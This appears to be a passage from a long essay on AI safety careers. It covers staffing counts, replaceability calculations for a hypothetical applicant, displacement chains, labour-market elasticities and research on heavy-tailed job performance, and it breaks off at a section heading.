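Suppose 90 percent of academic AI work is on capabilities, and 5 percent of that also helps with short-term safety. Another 2 percent of academic AI work is directly on short-term safety, and 10 percent of all short-term safety work carries over to long-term safety. Under the formula, 0.65 percent of academic AI work then counts toward long-term safety, which is equivalent to 585 of 90,000 researchers. The original argument applies an 80 percent discount because most academics aren't trying to solve the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 people. That is similar to the 110 or so researchers in a review of the safety work published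 in 2019. If only 1 percent of short-term safety work carries over, the estimate falls from 117 people to 12.

Critics mainly objected to the discount. One guessed that people explicitly working on safety do about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, and that alignment needs focused attention that people pursuing other goals won't give it. Another was unsure whether work on a relevant topic is 10 percent or 98 percent less useful when the people doing it aren't thinking about catastrophic risks.

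Someone who used AI in hospital radiology thought the argument was, if anything, too cautious, because it left out industry. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models reliable, so he thought much of the work at dedicated safety organisations was far from neglected. But he also thought that more than 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the models work, and that research on their inner workings was still very neglected.

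Other replies accepted that academics contribute but doubted that this changes the ranking of problems. Animal welfare is still neglected even though thousands of biologists study animals. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort by lowering a problem's solvability score. If academics are likely to solve much of the problem anyway, doubling the dedicated workforce will solve less of what remains. Including academics in the headcount as well would count their contribution twice. The estimate's author also thought that AI safety remained highly neglected, even with the academics' contribution.

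The value of a newcomer's work depends partly on whether academics do the same work. If academics contribute as much as the dedicated staff and would otherwise do what the newcomer plans to do, they halve the value of that work under logarithmic returns. If they supply tools and methods instead, the newcomer may achieve more because of them.

Headcounts may also become less informative as AI does more of the research. Commenters on *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, an essay by someone who left cybersecurity to retrain in AI safety, disagree about what this means for human researchers. One expects human safety work to become more valuable before automation eventually makes it less valuable, and thinks automated research will need a lot of human supervision. Another thinks the most useful work has to be done before AI can do research at a human level, because by then people will have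 to rely on whatever safety methods they already have.

### Which kinds of work have the most people

The technical list assigns each organisation to one kind of work. Leaving out organisations that have closed, the largest categories and some of the smaller ones are:

| Main kind of work | Full-time staff | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or other technical research | 210 | Several topics at once, including training programmes for researchers |
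| Interpretability | 122 | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Evaluations | 100 | Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour |
| Language-model safety | 82 | Making the models behind chatbots behave safely |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | Studying systems that learn from rewards |
| Security | 21 | Finding and fixing ways to attack AI systems |
| Control | 11 | Limiting the harm a system can do even if it tries |
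| Agent foundations | 8 | Developing mathematical theories of goals and decisions |

These numbers are rough, especially for the small categories. For instance, all 40 technical staff at Anthropic count towards interpretability, so the table would miss anyone there who works on control. Still, interpretability and evaluations each have about ten times as many people as control or agent foundations.

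Of the 489 non-technical staff, about 220 work at organisations listed under governance, 160 at research organisations and 80 at advocacy groups. Five work in whistleblower support.

A separate count of AI governance in the United States found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. It was based on job titles from websites and LinkedIn, and left out government employees, most professors and people who work on technical alignment. Its author argued that the ratio should be reversed, because policy research does little good unless enough people take it to politicians. He compared researchers to surveyors, who make a crew of 1,000 builders much more productive but are less useful than a second builder in a crew of two.

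The author ran an advocacy organisation that most of the field's large funders had turned down, and he did not publish the list. Some of his assumptions weakened his case, though. For example, he left out his own ten staff, who would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He also considered researchers' own advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals, the ratio is still almost three to one.

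Even an accurate count doesn't show what the right ratio is. If 1 percent more research and 1 percent more advocacy would do the same amount of good, then one more advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. If the extra research would do 3.6 times as much good as the extra advocacy, then one more researcher is worth the same as one more advocate. The comparison with surveyors probably understates the value of research, because a survey is useful on only one building site, while advocates in many countries can use the same policy paper for years.

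In 2025, a newcomer who had spent about 30 hours looking into the field concluded that research was not its most neglected career, although most entry programmes train researchers. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, the newcomer knew of only three for people who wanted to do something other than research. Many people running organisations or working on policy had therefore had to prove themselves as researchers first. Fellowships that select for research skills turn away people who fall just short but may be excellent at government work or advocacy. They also give many people the impression that research is the only way into the field.

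The newcomer cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. The newcomer said that all of the top seven skills were related to management or communication. An experienced recruiter objected that leadership and policy expertise are not management or communication skills, and that the field already puts considerable effort into training people in policy. The survey was also about effective altruism as a whole rather than AI safety specifically, and a skill can be valuable to recruit without being rare.

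The recruiter also disagreed about managers. He would hire a former safety researcher over a business-school graduate who had managed people at a technology company, because he could teach the researcher to manage but couldn't teach the manager enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an organisation in the movement. All of them dropped out.

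Their objection applies mainly to people who manage researchers, and less to a press officer or an accountant. Beginners can still struggle to get such roles despite the shortage of training for them, because employers are reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff. A bad payroll or a missed legal deadline can seriously harm an organisation, while a failed research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Operations can therefore be short of experienced people but closed to beginners, so an experienced hospital administrator might reasonably see it as neglected, while a recent graduate should be more cautious.

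### Empty specialisms in a crowded field

*I got into AI at the worst time possible* describes a field that felt both saturated and understaffed to someone applying for jobs in it. The applicant had planned to work on AI since 2015 and left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 with a grant to retrain. ChatGPT came out two months later, and soon hundreds of people were applying for each job. Yet the applicant estimated that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI safety full time, and perhaps as few as 300.

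Someone who worked in AI policy replied that many very important topics had fewer than five people seriously working on them, since newcomers tend to follow whatever is popular. Another commenter suggested that the author combine the old career with the new one by protecting AI models from theft or preventing them from escaping human control. This work seemed to lack people who both knew cybersecurity and cared about the risks of advanced AI.

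The harm from neglecting a specialism depends partly on how it relates to the rest of the field. If researchers have two methods for supervising AI systems and either would be enough, neglecting one does little harm. But if a safe system needs both the right goal and a training method that reliably instils it, progress on one can't make up for neglect of the other. A specialism may also be neglected because nobody will pay for the work or supervise a beginner.

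A person can reach almost any answer about neglectedness by choosing the category. Ruth, the hospital engineer, could say that she would be joining 1,100 people in AI safety, 100 in evaluations, or perhaps three who test for one particular dangerous ability. Under logarithmic returns, she would do about 33 times as much good in the group of three as in the group of 100, but only if the two groups' problems were equally valuable. If testing for that one ability accounts for 3 percent of the value of all evaluations, she would do no more good there than elsewhere in evaluations, and if it accounts for 15 percent, she would do five times as much.

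## What changes when one person takes a job

A headcount gives Ruth a rough idea of how much good one more AI tester would do. Once the nonprofit offers her its vacancy, she can ask something more specific: how would the world differ if she accepted? The answer depends on what she would do otherwise, and on the next-best candidate, whom the nonprofit would probably hire if she declined. Call him Daniel. The calculation needs five numbers:

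- v: the value of Ruth's work in the job.
- a: the value of her work in her best alternative, which is to stay at the hospital.
- u: the value of Daniel's work in the job.
- w: the value of Daniel's work elsewhere.
- q: the chance that the nonprofit would fill the post without Ruth.

If Ruth accepts, she contributes v and Daniel contributes w. If she declines, she contributes a. There is then a chance q that Daniel gets the job and contributes u, and a chance 1 − q that the post stays empty and he contributes w as before. The net effect of accepting is the difference between the two totals:

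(v + w) − (a + qu + (1 − q)w) = v − a − q(u − w)

The first part, v − a, is the change in Ruth's own work. The second, q(u − w), is the expected loss from Daniel working elsewhere.

Suppose v is 100, a is 40 and u is 80. Ruth's direct impact is 100. If she compares herself only with Daniel, she gets 100 − 80 = 20, which is less than the 40 she contributes at the hospital, so she would turn the job down. Neither the 100 nor the 20 accounts for what Daniel does next. The table gives the net effect with that included.

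| Value of Daniel's work elsewhere (w) | Post would stay empty (q = 0) | 70 percent chance of filling it (q = 0.7) | Certain to fill it (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4 | −20 |
| 50 | 60 | 39 | 30 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the bottom row, the nonprofit's chance of finding someone else makes no difference. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses this case. If Daniel would certainly have taken the job, Ruth frees him to do something else, and if nobody would have taken it, she gets full credit for the work. These outcomes are equally good as long as Daniel is equally useful elsewhere.

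Daniel's value elsewhere is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it can change the answer a great deal. With q at 0.7, raising w from 0 to 80 raises the net effect by 56 points, whereas with w at 50, raising q from 0 to 1 lowers it by only 30. A one-point error in v or a matters slightly more than a one-point error in w, but Ruth knows her own abilities and alternative fairly well. She can also ask the nonprofit how good the other applicants were, but she probably can't ask Daniel about his plans.

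Arden Koehler, then a researcher at 80,000 Hours, pressed Todd on this point in their conversation. If there are only a hundred good openings on the most pressing problems and Ruth takes the last one, Daniel can't do anything comparable. Todd agreed that Ruth would then be more replaceable, but pointed out that Daniel could still earn to give. So w has a minimum value, though perhaps a low one. If Daniel's donations are worth 10, Ruth's net effect is 11.

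Todd expresses replaceability as a "replaceability factor", the true impact of a job divided by its apparent impact. If we leave out what Ruth gives up at the hospital, her factor is 79 percent when w is 50 and 44 percent when w is 0.

Some jobs have a low q for obvious reasons. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of someone who already has a government security clearance when a crisis begins and normal hiring is too slow. It also mentions jobs with low pay, personal risk or high turnover, but warns that they can damage a person's health. A civil servant who knows a subject well can sometimes argue for a new piece of work and then do it, in which case there was no post for anyone else to fill. Other posts may stay empty only for a while. If the nonprofit needed three more months to hire Daniel for a three-year job, it would lose a twelfth of the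 work, which is like a q of 11/12.

### Following the chain

Daniel's next job may be one that somebody else would have had, and that person then needs another job too. This series of moves is a displacement chain, which is what 80,000 Hours meant in 2015 by "complicated ripple effects". Suppose Daniel takes a job at a second organisation that Mei would have had, Mei takes one at a third that Tom would have had, and Tom leaves the field. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all three organisations are certain to fill their posts.

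| Post | If Ruth accepts | If Ruth declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | Ruth: 100 | Daniel: 80 | 20 |
| Second organisation | Daniel: 70 | Mei: 60 | 10 |
| Third organisation | Mei: 50 | Tom: 30 | 20 |
| Outside the field | Tom: 0 | Ruth: 40 | −40 |

Ruth's net effect is 10, with w at 30. Daniel's direct work at the second organisation is worth 70, but w is lower because he displaces Mei, and Mei displaces Tom. If Ruth used 70 for w, she would get a net effect of 50. She would be counting only Daniel's direct impact, which is the same mistake as counting only her own. If Tom finds a post worth 25 that would otherwise have stayed empty, w rises to 55 and Ruth's net effect to 35.

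Ruth's departure also starts a chain at the hospital, which will probably hire another engineer and so lose less than the full value of her work. If her work there is worth 40, her replacement's is worth 35, and the replacement would otherwise have done nothing of similar value, then a is only 5. With Tom outside the field, the net effect is 45 instead of 10.

A new employee also saves colleagues time. A commenter on the essay about coworkers who share one's values suggested that a lawyer could save an organisation four years of full-time work every year on paperwork and legal research. The essay's author replied that this counts only if the post would have stayed empty or the other candidate wouldn't have saved as much time. In the formula, the time Ruth saves her colleagues is part of v, and the time Daniel would have saved them is part of u.

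When people respond to each other's choices, a job that nobody else would do is not necessarily the best one to take. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends a "portfolio approach", in which members of a community work out how best to divide themselves among all the good openings, and each tries to move the community closer to that division. Suppose there is also a vacancy in computer security, where Ruth would achieve 90 and Daniel 30. Ruth is better than Daniel at both jobs, but she should take the security job because her advantage over him is larger there. The total is 170 if she does the security and he does the testing, and 130 if they swap.

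Greg Lewis, the doctor who estimated how many lives doctors save, later chose to work on preventing catastrophic pandemics, partly because his medical training made him one of the people best placed to do it. This reasoning only works if others make the complementary move. 80,000 Hours accepts that many useful swaps never happen, so Ruth should reason from what Daniel is likely to do, which may be quite different from the ideal.

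### Comparing yourself with the last person hired

Nobody can trace a whole displacement chain, but nobody needs to if all jobs in a field are equally valuable and each person does equally well in any of them. Suppose Ruth's work is worth 100, Daniel's 80, Mei's 60 and Tom's 40, and Tom gets a job only if Ruth stays out. Daniel and Mei work in the field either way, so Ruth only needs to compare herself with Tom. The gap between them is 60, which equals the sum of the three differences of 20 along the chain.

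One writer in effective altruism recommended a similar comparison, borrowed from baseball. Wins Above Replacement, a baseball statistic, estimates how many more games a team wins with a certain player than with the substitute it would otherwise call up. The writer distinguished four ways to measure the impact of taking a job:

- The naive view counts everything the person achieves in the job.
- The single comparison view subtracts what the next-best candidate would have achieved in it.
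- The replacement view subtracts what someone barely good enough to enter the field would have achieved.
- The "God view" compares everything that happens if the person takes the job with everything that happens otherwise.

The God view is correct by definition, but nobody has the information to use it. The other views can give very different advice. Suppose a hockey team's left wingers are rated 90, 60 and 10 for ability, its right wingers are rated 60, 55 and 50, and it can sign either a left or a right winger rated 100. The right winger looks like the better signing if each is compared with the best current player in his position, because he is 40 points better and the left winger is only 10 points better. But each would push out the weakest player in his position, so if everyone gets equal time on the ice, the team gains 90 points from signing the left winger and 50 from signing the right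 winger.

The writer then tested the four views by simulating two fields on a computer. Talent followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far better than most, and jobs varied in how much they let a person get done. In each field, the most talented person got the best job, the next most talented got the second best, and so on until the jobs ran out. Anyone without a job contributed nothing. The program drew one employed person at random from each field and treated the two as a single career changer with two options. It then calculated which field was better under each view, and repeated the process 10,000 times for each scenario. The table shows how often Field A was better under each view.

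| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields have 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Same sizes, but people in A are more talented | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| B has only 100 people and 10 jobs | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| B has only 200 people for its 100 jobs | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

The single comparison view went badly wrong in the third scenario, where it favoured the small field about three times out of four. With fewer people, the gaps between them tend to be larger, so each person looks harder to replace. But that first gap matters much less when everyone further down also moves, so Ruth shouldn't choose a tiny specialism just because the runner-up there is far behind her. The naive view did worst in the second and fourth scenarios, where it favoured Field A too often.

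The replacement view came close to the God view every time, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The table shows only how often each view favoured Field A, and two views can match on this while disagreeing about many individual choices. A coin toss would have done about as well as the replacement view in the first and third scenarios. The simulations also fixed the number of jobs and assumed that everyone either moved immediately to another job in the same field or dropped out and did nothing useful. A comparison with the last person hired should do well under these assumptions.

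The writer put only a 15 percent chance on people having noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view. The code might contain errors, and it is unclear whom to count as part of a field. In another test, the career changer compared herself with the average person in each field and chose the wrong field in at least 30 percent of runs of the second scenario. Ruth can use this by asking people who know the field what the weakest recent hire is like, and whether that person would have found a job if there had been one more good applicant.

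### Whether one more applicant means one more job

Real employers sometimes hire more people when more good candidates apply, whereas in the simulations each newcomer displaces someone. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's 2014 analysis for 80,000 Hours, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, finds that in the basic model of supply and demand, adding one person to a labour market creates between zero and one extra jobs.

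An extra worker slightly lowers wages. Employers then create some jobs, and some existing workers leave for other industries. Suppose that for each $100 fall in annual pay, employers create three jobs and one worker leaves. One newcomer then lowers annual pay by $25, which on average creates 0.75 jobs and leads 0.25 existing workers to leave. More generally, if employers create d jobs for a given fall in pay and s workers leave, the newcomer adds d/(d + s) jobs. Economists measure these responses in percentages and call them the elasticities of labour demand and supply.

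If a thousand extra applicants would lead employers to create 500 jobs, each applicant adds half a job on average, even though no employer recalculates salaries because one person applied. Someone who takes a job may also displace another person, who then takes a job from a third, and so on. An average of 0.5 means that about half of these chains end with somebody in an additional job and the other half with somebody leaving the field.

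The analysis suggests that a newcomer adds fewer than 0.5 jobs in banking and consultancy, because people there can easily move to other industries, and perhaps 0.5 to 1 in charities, where people want the work enough to stay when pay falls. Where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical schools, the figure is close to zero. But qualified British doctors face a more open market, and Lewis estimates that one more of them adds about 0.6 jobs. A person can therefore be almost completely replaceable as an applicant to medical school but much less so as a doctor a few years later.

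These figures are mostly informed guesses. 80,000 Hours found little research on particular industries, and what exists is inconsistent. One study of nurses found that if a hospital raises pay by 1 percent, the supply of nurses willing to work there rises by 1.3 to 3.8 percent. Another study put the rise at 0.1 percent. The estimate for charities also assumes that pay falls when more people want to work there. If a nonprofit has a grant for six posts at a fixed salary, it will hire six people whether 50 or 500 apply. More good applicants might help it win a larger grant next year, but that effect is slower and less certain.

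Some employers hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so a person who joins takes nobody's place. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls this threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. Kuhn also argues that employers' decisions are so hard to observe from outside that replaceability is often impossible to assess.

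Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Kuhn's essay. He argued that an employer is likely to raise its hiring standard over time as more good people enter the industry, so a new trader might displace nobody this year but make it slightly harder for others to get in later. He added that knowing little about employers is no reason to assume that every newcomer adds a whole job. Without better information, he would rely on elasticities. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that a newcomer usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

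If Ruth adds half a job, and everyone hired would do work worth 100 while people who leave the field contribute nothing, she adds 50. Subtracting the 40 she gives up at the hospital leaves a net effect of 10. This estimate is crude but useful when she knows something about the field and nothing about the other applicants.

### Following the chain through the whole economy

In his own essay, which Todd called the best attempt he knew of to model replaceability, Christiano follows the displacement chain much further. Each person who moves pushes somebody else into another job and changes wages slightly. In a large and efficient labour market, the extra labour ends up wherever employers will pay most for one more worker. It would then hardly matter whether Ruth went to the nonprofit or stayed at the hospital, because the economy would have the same number of software engineers doing much the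 same work.

Her choice might still matter if it determined which of her skills she used. Suppose she could work as either an engineer or a nurse, and chose nursing. If other people with both skills were undecided between the same two jobs, one of them would tend to choose engineering instead of nursing, offsetting her choice. Christiano thinks such people probably exist in a large economy unless one option is clearly more attractive than the other.

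The remaining effect comes from differences in people's values. The more people choose jobs for the good they do rather than for the money, the more work shifts from what produces the most economic value to what helps others most. Ruth contributes slightly to this shift when she takes a lower-paid job because it does more good. If the nonprofit pays $30,000 a year less than the hospital, her cheaper labour is something like a $30,000 annual donation to AI safety. Christiano suggested comparing careers with donations in roughly this way, by asking how much each changes what people are willing to work for or to pay for.

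He was unsure whether the later steps were right and hoped people who knew more economics would improve them. He also acknowledged that the argument fails when someone's values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the job, unless people with different values can trade directly. The argument seems more convincing for hospital software than for AI safety. Thousands of engineers could take Ruth's place at the hospital, whereas a field of about 1,100 people, with many specialised posts and grant-funded salaries, is far from an efficient market. For Ruth, the argument is a good reason to use a low figure for a, but a weaker reason to think the nonprofit would do just as well without her.

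### When the freed candidate has other priorities

So far Daniel's work has counted at full value wherever he goes, which is reasonable if he and Ruth agree about what is worth doing. But suppose he would otherwise work on farm animal welfare, where he would achieve 80 by his own standards, and Ruth thinks that work is worth a tenth as much. Then w is 8 to her, and with the original numbers, her net effect falls from 60 to about 10.

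An essay on displacement chains in effective altruism argues that differences like this build up along the chain. The other applicants for an AI safety job probably care about AI safety. The people they displace from other jobs are less likely to share Ruth's priorities, and people further along may not be trying to do good at all. If the chain stays within effective altruism, the value of the work to Ruth eventually stops falling. For example, if a tenth of the movement shares her top priority, the work at the far end should still be worth at least about a tenth as much to her as work on that priority.

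On this argument, people with unusual priorities should prefer options where most of the good comes from their own work, such as a post that would otherwise stay empty, or earning to give. They should be more wary of popular jobs that serve many causes, such as raising money for the whole movement. By taking such a job, someone who cares mainly about AI may free a strong candidate to work on global health. The essay makes exceptions for people who accept the movement's overall priorities, want to build skills, or would do the job much better than the person they displace.

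The discount shouldn't always be this severe, since Ruth might be wrong about farm animals. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that Daniel's work is worth the full 80, its expected value to her is 26, and her net effect rises to about 22. The same reasoning applies to disagreements within AI safety. If Ruth thinks Daniel's preferred research method is useless, freeing him to pursue it does no good by her standards, even though both of them would count as safety researchers.

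By the same logic, someone could in theory apply to an organisation whose cause she cares little about, so that a more committed applicant has to work on her preferred cause instead. The essay rejects this because it probably wouldn't be the most effective option, and because it would require misleading the employer, which would damage trust in the community.

Freeing Daniel does the least good when he isn't trying to help anyone. But that lack of concern can also lower u, what he would achieve in the job. Koehler and colleagues discuss journalists and academics, who have some freedom to choose their subjects. A reporter who cares about a neglected problem may cover it when an equally skilled colleague would write about something else, which makes her hard to replace. Ruth might have a similar advantage if the nonprofit lets its engineers choose which tests to build.

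### What an employer should ask

An employer that wants to do as much good as possible should consider both how good each candidate would be in the job and what each would do if it hired someone else. GiveWell has hired analysts who might otherwise have become consultants, so most of the good they do at GiveWell is good they wouldn't have done elsewhere. Hiring an equally able candidate who would otherwise run an excellent charity adds less good overall.

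Suppose the nonprofit will hire either Ruth or Daniel, and Daniel's work elsewhere is worth 50. Hiring Ruth gives a total of 100 + 50 = 150, while hiring Daniel gives 80 + 40 = 120. The difference of 30 is also Ruth's net effect when q is 1, so an employer and a candidate with the same aims and information should agree. If Ruth's alternative were worth 75 instead of 40, hiring Daniel would give 155, and the nonprofit should choose him even though she would do the job better.

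The person who made this argument expected it to change very few hiring decisions. Often there is no second candidate worth hiring, or the better one is so much better that the alternatives don't matter. Critics also pointed out that an employer can't easily check the quality of complex work. A charity analyst who finds a problem that makes her last three months of research irrelevant is more likely to mention it if she cares about the result than if she cares mainly about her career. A committed candidate may therefore be worth more in the job than her skills suggest, and that extra value can outweigh the good she would do elsewhere.

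Employers would also have trouble getting honest answers. If the nonprofit favoured candidates with worse alternatives, Ruth would have a reason to play down the good she does at the hospital. The nonprofit might learn more by discussing the alternatives openly once it has two people it would be happy to hire. Ruth and Daniel each know the most about their own plans, and the nonprofit can best judge how much better one of them would be at the job.

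## How far the best candidate stands above the next

In the example of the testing nonprofit, Daniel's work was worth 80 to Ruth's 100. Many people in effective altruism would expect a much larger gap. They argue that job performance is heavy-tailed, so the person an employer picks is usually far better than the runner-up and hard to replace. If they are right, Ruth can take the job without worrying much that Daniel would have done it nearly as well.

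In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed because one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town put together, but height is not, because even a very tall person adds little to the town's combined height.

Heavy-tailed results alone don't show that the best candidate stands far above the next, because an employer has to choose before anyone has done the job. Ex-post performance is what people actually achieve, and ex-ante performance is what an employer could have predicted when hiring them. Lottery winnings are extremely heavy-tailed ex post, but ex ante every ticket is worth the same. If hiring were like that, an employer would expect to lose nothing by taking its second choice.

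### What people turned out to achieve

Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Benjamin Todd reviewed the research in their 2021 paper *How much does performance differ between people*. They recommend asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy. Their main measure is the share of total output that comes from the top 1 percent of people, which ranges from 4 percent to over 80 percent among the heavy-tailed cases they found.

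| What the researchers counted | Share of the top 1 percent | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator | over 80% | no multiple, since the median founder gets nothing |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, for authors with at least six | 46% | 26 |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 4.0% | 3.8 |
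| Output of cooks and others in medium-complexity jobs | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| Output of mail carriers and others in low-complexity jobs | 3.0% | 1.4 |

The shares for cooks and mail carriers look twice as high as they should be. A share of 3.7 percent would mean that the top 1 percent of cooks produce 3.7 times the average. But by the review's own figures, even the best cook in ten thousand produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook. With the spread that Daniel and Todd report, a normal distribution (a bell curve) would give the top 1 percent of cooks about 1.8 percent of output and the top 1 percent of mail carriers about 1.5 percent. They warned readers that they had not checked every spreadsheet thoroughly. The error matters because they use the cooks to show that a heavy-tailed job can look much like an ordinary one, but with the lower figure, scientists' papers are more than twice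 as concentrated as cooks' output.

Psychologists and management researchers have argued for years about the shape of these distributions. In 2012, O'Boyle and Aguinis reported on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law, or Pareto distribution, rather than a normal one. In a power law, the number of people above a given level falls by a fixed factor each time the level doubles. The tail index sets this factor. If the index is 2, a quarter of the people who reach 100 also reach 200, and a quarter of those reach 400.

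Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law*, replied that this conclusion does not follow. They discussed the processes that produce different distributions and compared the normal and Pareto (power-law) distributions with the lognormal, in which the logarithm of performance follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can also have a long tail, so evidence that performance isn't normal does not show that it follows a power law. *How much do people differ in productivity*, Todd's summary of the review for 80,000 Hours, adds that lognormal and power-law distributions are notoriously difficult to tell apart and that the lognormal usually seems to fit better, if anything.

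Other critics objected to what O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured. Beck, Beatty and Sackett, in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2013), set out seven criteria that a measure must meet before researchers can use it to infer the distribution of job performance. They defined performance as what people do at work, not the results, and concluded that it is normally distributed. They agreed that the results in the 2012 samples were very far from normal. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, explains how both can be true. Counts such as home runs, sales and publications can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so they can appear to follow a power law even if ability doesn't.

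Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, then asked what makes some tails heavier than others. They used 229 datasets with 633,876 observations, from occupations that included research, politics, sales and manufacturing. They found heavier tails where:

- earlier output makes further output cheaper, as when a travel agent gets repeat business without having to find new clients;
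- a few people can capture most of the rewards;
- workers decide for themselves how to do the job;
- productivity has no low ceiling.

Performance in complex jobs was also more likely to follow a power law. Daniel and Todd doubted the statistical methods in this line of research and gave it little weight. Later work by some of the researchers behind it also moved away from the pure power law. Aguinis, Ji and Joo studied publications by researchers in mathematics, genetics (45,007 people) and two branches of psychology. A power law with an exponential cutoff fit best, which means extremely productive researchers are rarer than a pure power law would predict.

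The conditions are still useful for thinking about particular jobs. If Ruth writes a test that every AI company can run at almost no extra cost, and she chooses which tests to build, her work could be worth several times a colleague's. There is little more the nonprofit's bookkeeper can achieve once the accounts are correct and on time, so a single figure for "AI safety work" would hide the difference between the two jobs.

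### Why results differ more than ability

On the New York Times fiction list, the top 1 percent of authors stay more than 25 times as long as the median author. One reader of the review doubted that they were 25 times as talented, and thought it more likely that they and their marketing teams were slightly better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so there too a small difference in quality produces a huge difference in sales. A landscaping company, by contrast, doesn't need the best landscaper in the world.

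Early success can also compound, a process called cumulative advantage. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of a wide receiver in American football. If he catches well early in the season, the quarterback throws to him more often, and he scores more touchdowns without getting any faster. Similarly, a scientist with a few early papers attracts productive collaborators more easily, and journal editors may be more inclined to accept her work. Two equally able people can therefore end up with very different records if one was luckier at the start.

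The world may lose much less without the person who comes first than her results suggest. Suppose two researchers are about to discover the same flaw in a safety method, and the first to publish gets nearly all the citations. If the second is five days behind, the world learns of the flaw only five days sooner because of the first. She might get the same number of citations if he were five years behind, even though the world would then learn of it five years sooner because of her.

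The bias can also go the other way. Citations may undercount the work of someone who opens up a new area of research for others. Some safety work may be useful only if a particular AI company adopts it, and a slight improvement in the work could determine whether the company does.

Real differences in ability can also produce a heavy tail. One common explanation is that output depends on the product of several abilities, such as intelligence and effort, but this effect is often small. If two abilities each vary as much as IQ scores do, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1 percent of people produce about 1.6 percent of total output when output is the product of the two, compared with 1.4 percent when it depends on one alone. A really heavy tail would require many more factors, or factors that vary much more.

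A second, stronger mechanism is what economists call o-ring production, in which a task succeeds only if every step goes right. If a project has 50 steps, an engineer who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete about 8 percent of such projects, while one who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete about 61 percent. Many research projects resemble this to some extent, although a colleague who checks each step can catch many of the less reliable engineer's mistakes.

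### What employers could have predicted

The best evidence that heavy-tailed performance is partly predictable comes from science. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, who analysed more than 450,000 papers in physics journals. The study focused on 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. In its model, a paper's citation count is a random draw for that paper, which represents luck, multiplied by a number that belongs to the scientist and stays constant throughout her career. The researchers called this second number an ability factor.

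Luck varies much more than ability in this model. A paper at the 99th percentile for luck gets 9.4 times the citations of a typical paper by the same scientist, while a scientist at the 99th percentile for ability gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. Luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in citations between individual papers, measured on a logarithmic scale. It mostly averages out over dozens of papers, so differences between careers reflect mainly ability and the number of papers.

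The study can't show how much of the ability factor is ability. Anything that raises a scientist's citations throughout her career counts towards it, including a famous university or a good reputation. If people cite her partly because others already do, her record will predict future citations better than it predicts the value of her work. The forecast is also limited because Sinatra and colleagues used a citation index that includes a scientist's old papers, and further citations to these are easier to predict than the success of papers she hasn't written yet.

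The method also needs a long record. Daniel and Todd say it works for scientists at least 15 years into their careers, which rules out almost everyone who applies for a junior post in AI safety. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, provides some evidence about younger people. Each extra point a contestant scores is associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications later and 4.5 percent more citations. If these increases compound, a ten-point lead is associated with about 55 percent more citations. This is a substantial difference between group averages, but individuals vary a great deal around those averages.

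Experts are often good at sorting people or projects into broad groups. Of the inventions that a Canadian programme rated highest, 55 percent succeeded commercially. None of those it rated lowest did, although many inventors with bad ratings went ahead anyway. But an employer with two strong finalists already knows that both belong in the top group, and these results give no reason to think the employer could tell which is better.

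Daniel and Todd became slightly less confident that predictable performance is often very heavy-tailed. They still guessed that this holds in many complex jobs where output can grow without limit, but called it debatable. 80,000 Hours adds that differences in people's expected future performance will typically be smaller than past results suggest. It also says that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. The review's figures for scientists don't support an increase this large. Career citations are about 1.5 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 80th, and about twice as high at the 95th. The ability factor alone is about 20 percent higher at the 90th percentile than at the 80th.

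The review's tables include no AI safety researchers, so applying its findings to them assumes that they resemble physicists, or perhaps startup founders. Citations would also be a poor measure of their work, because the most useful part may be an unpublished test or a conversation with a government official.

A rough substitute is a survey in which leaders in effective altruism estimated how much more their first choice for a job was worth than their second. The median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff, and the means were $88,737 and $455,278. Since the means are about twice the medians, some respondents must have reported much larger gaps than the rest. But these are employers' opinions of people they had only just chosen, and the survey wasn't specifically about AI safety. We also can't calculate the gap as a share of the first choice's value, because we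 don't know what the first choice was worth.

### The gap among 100 candidates

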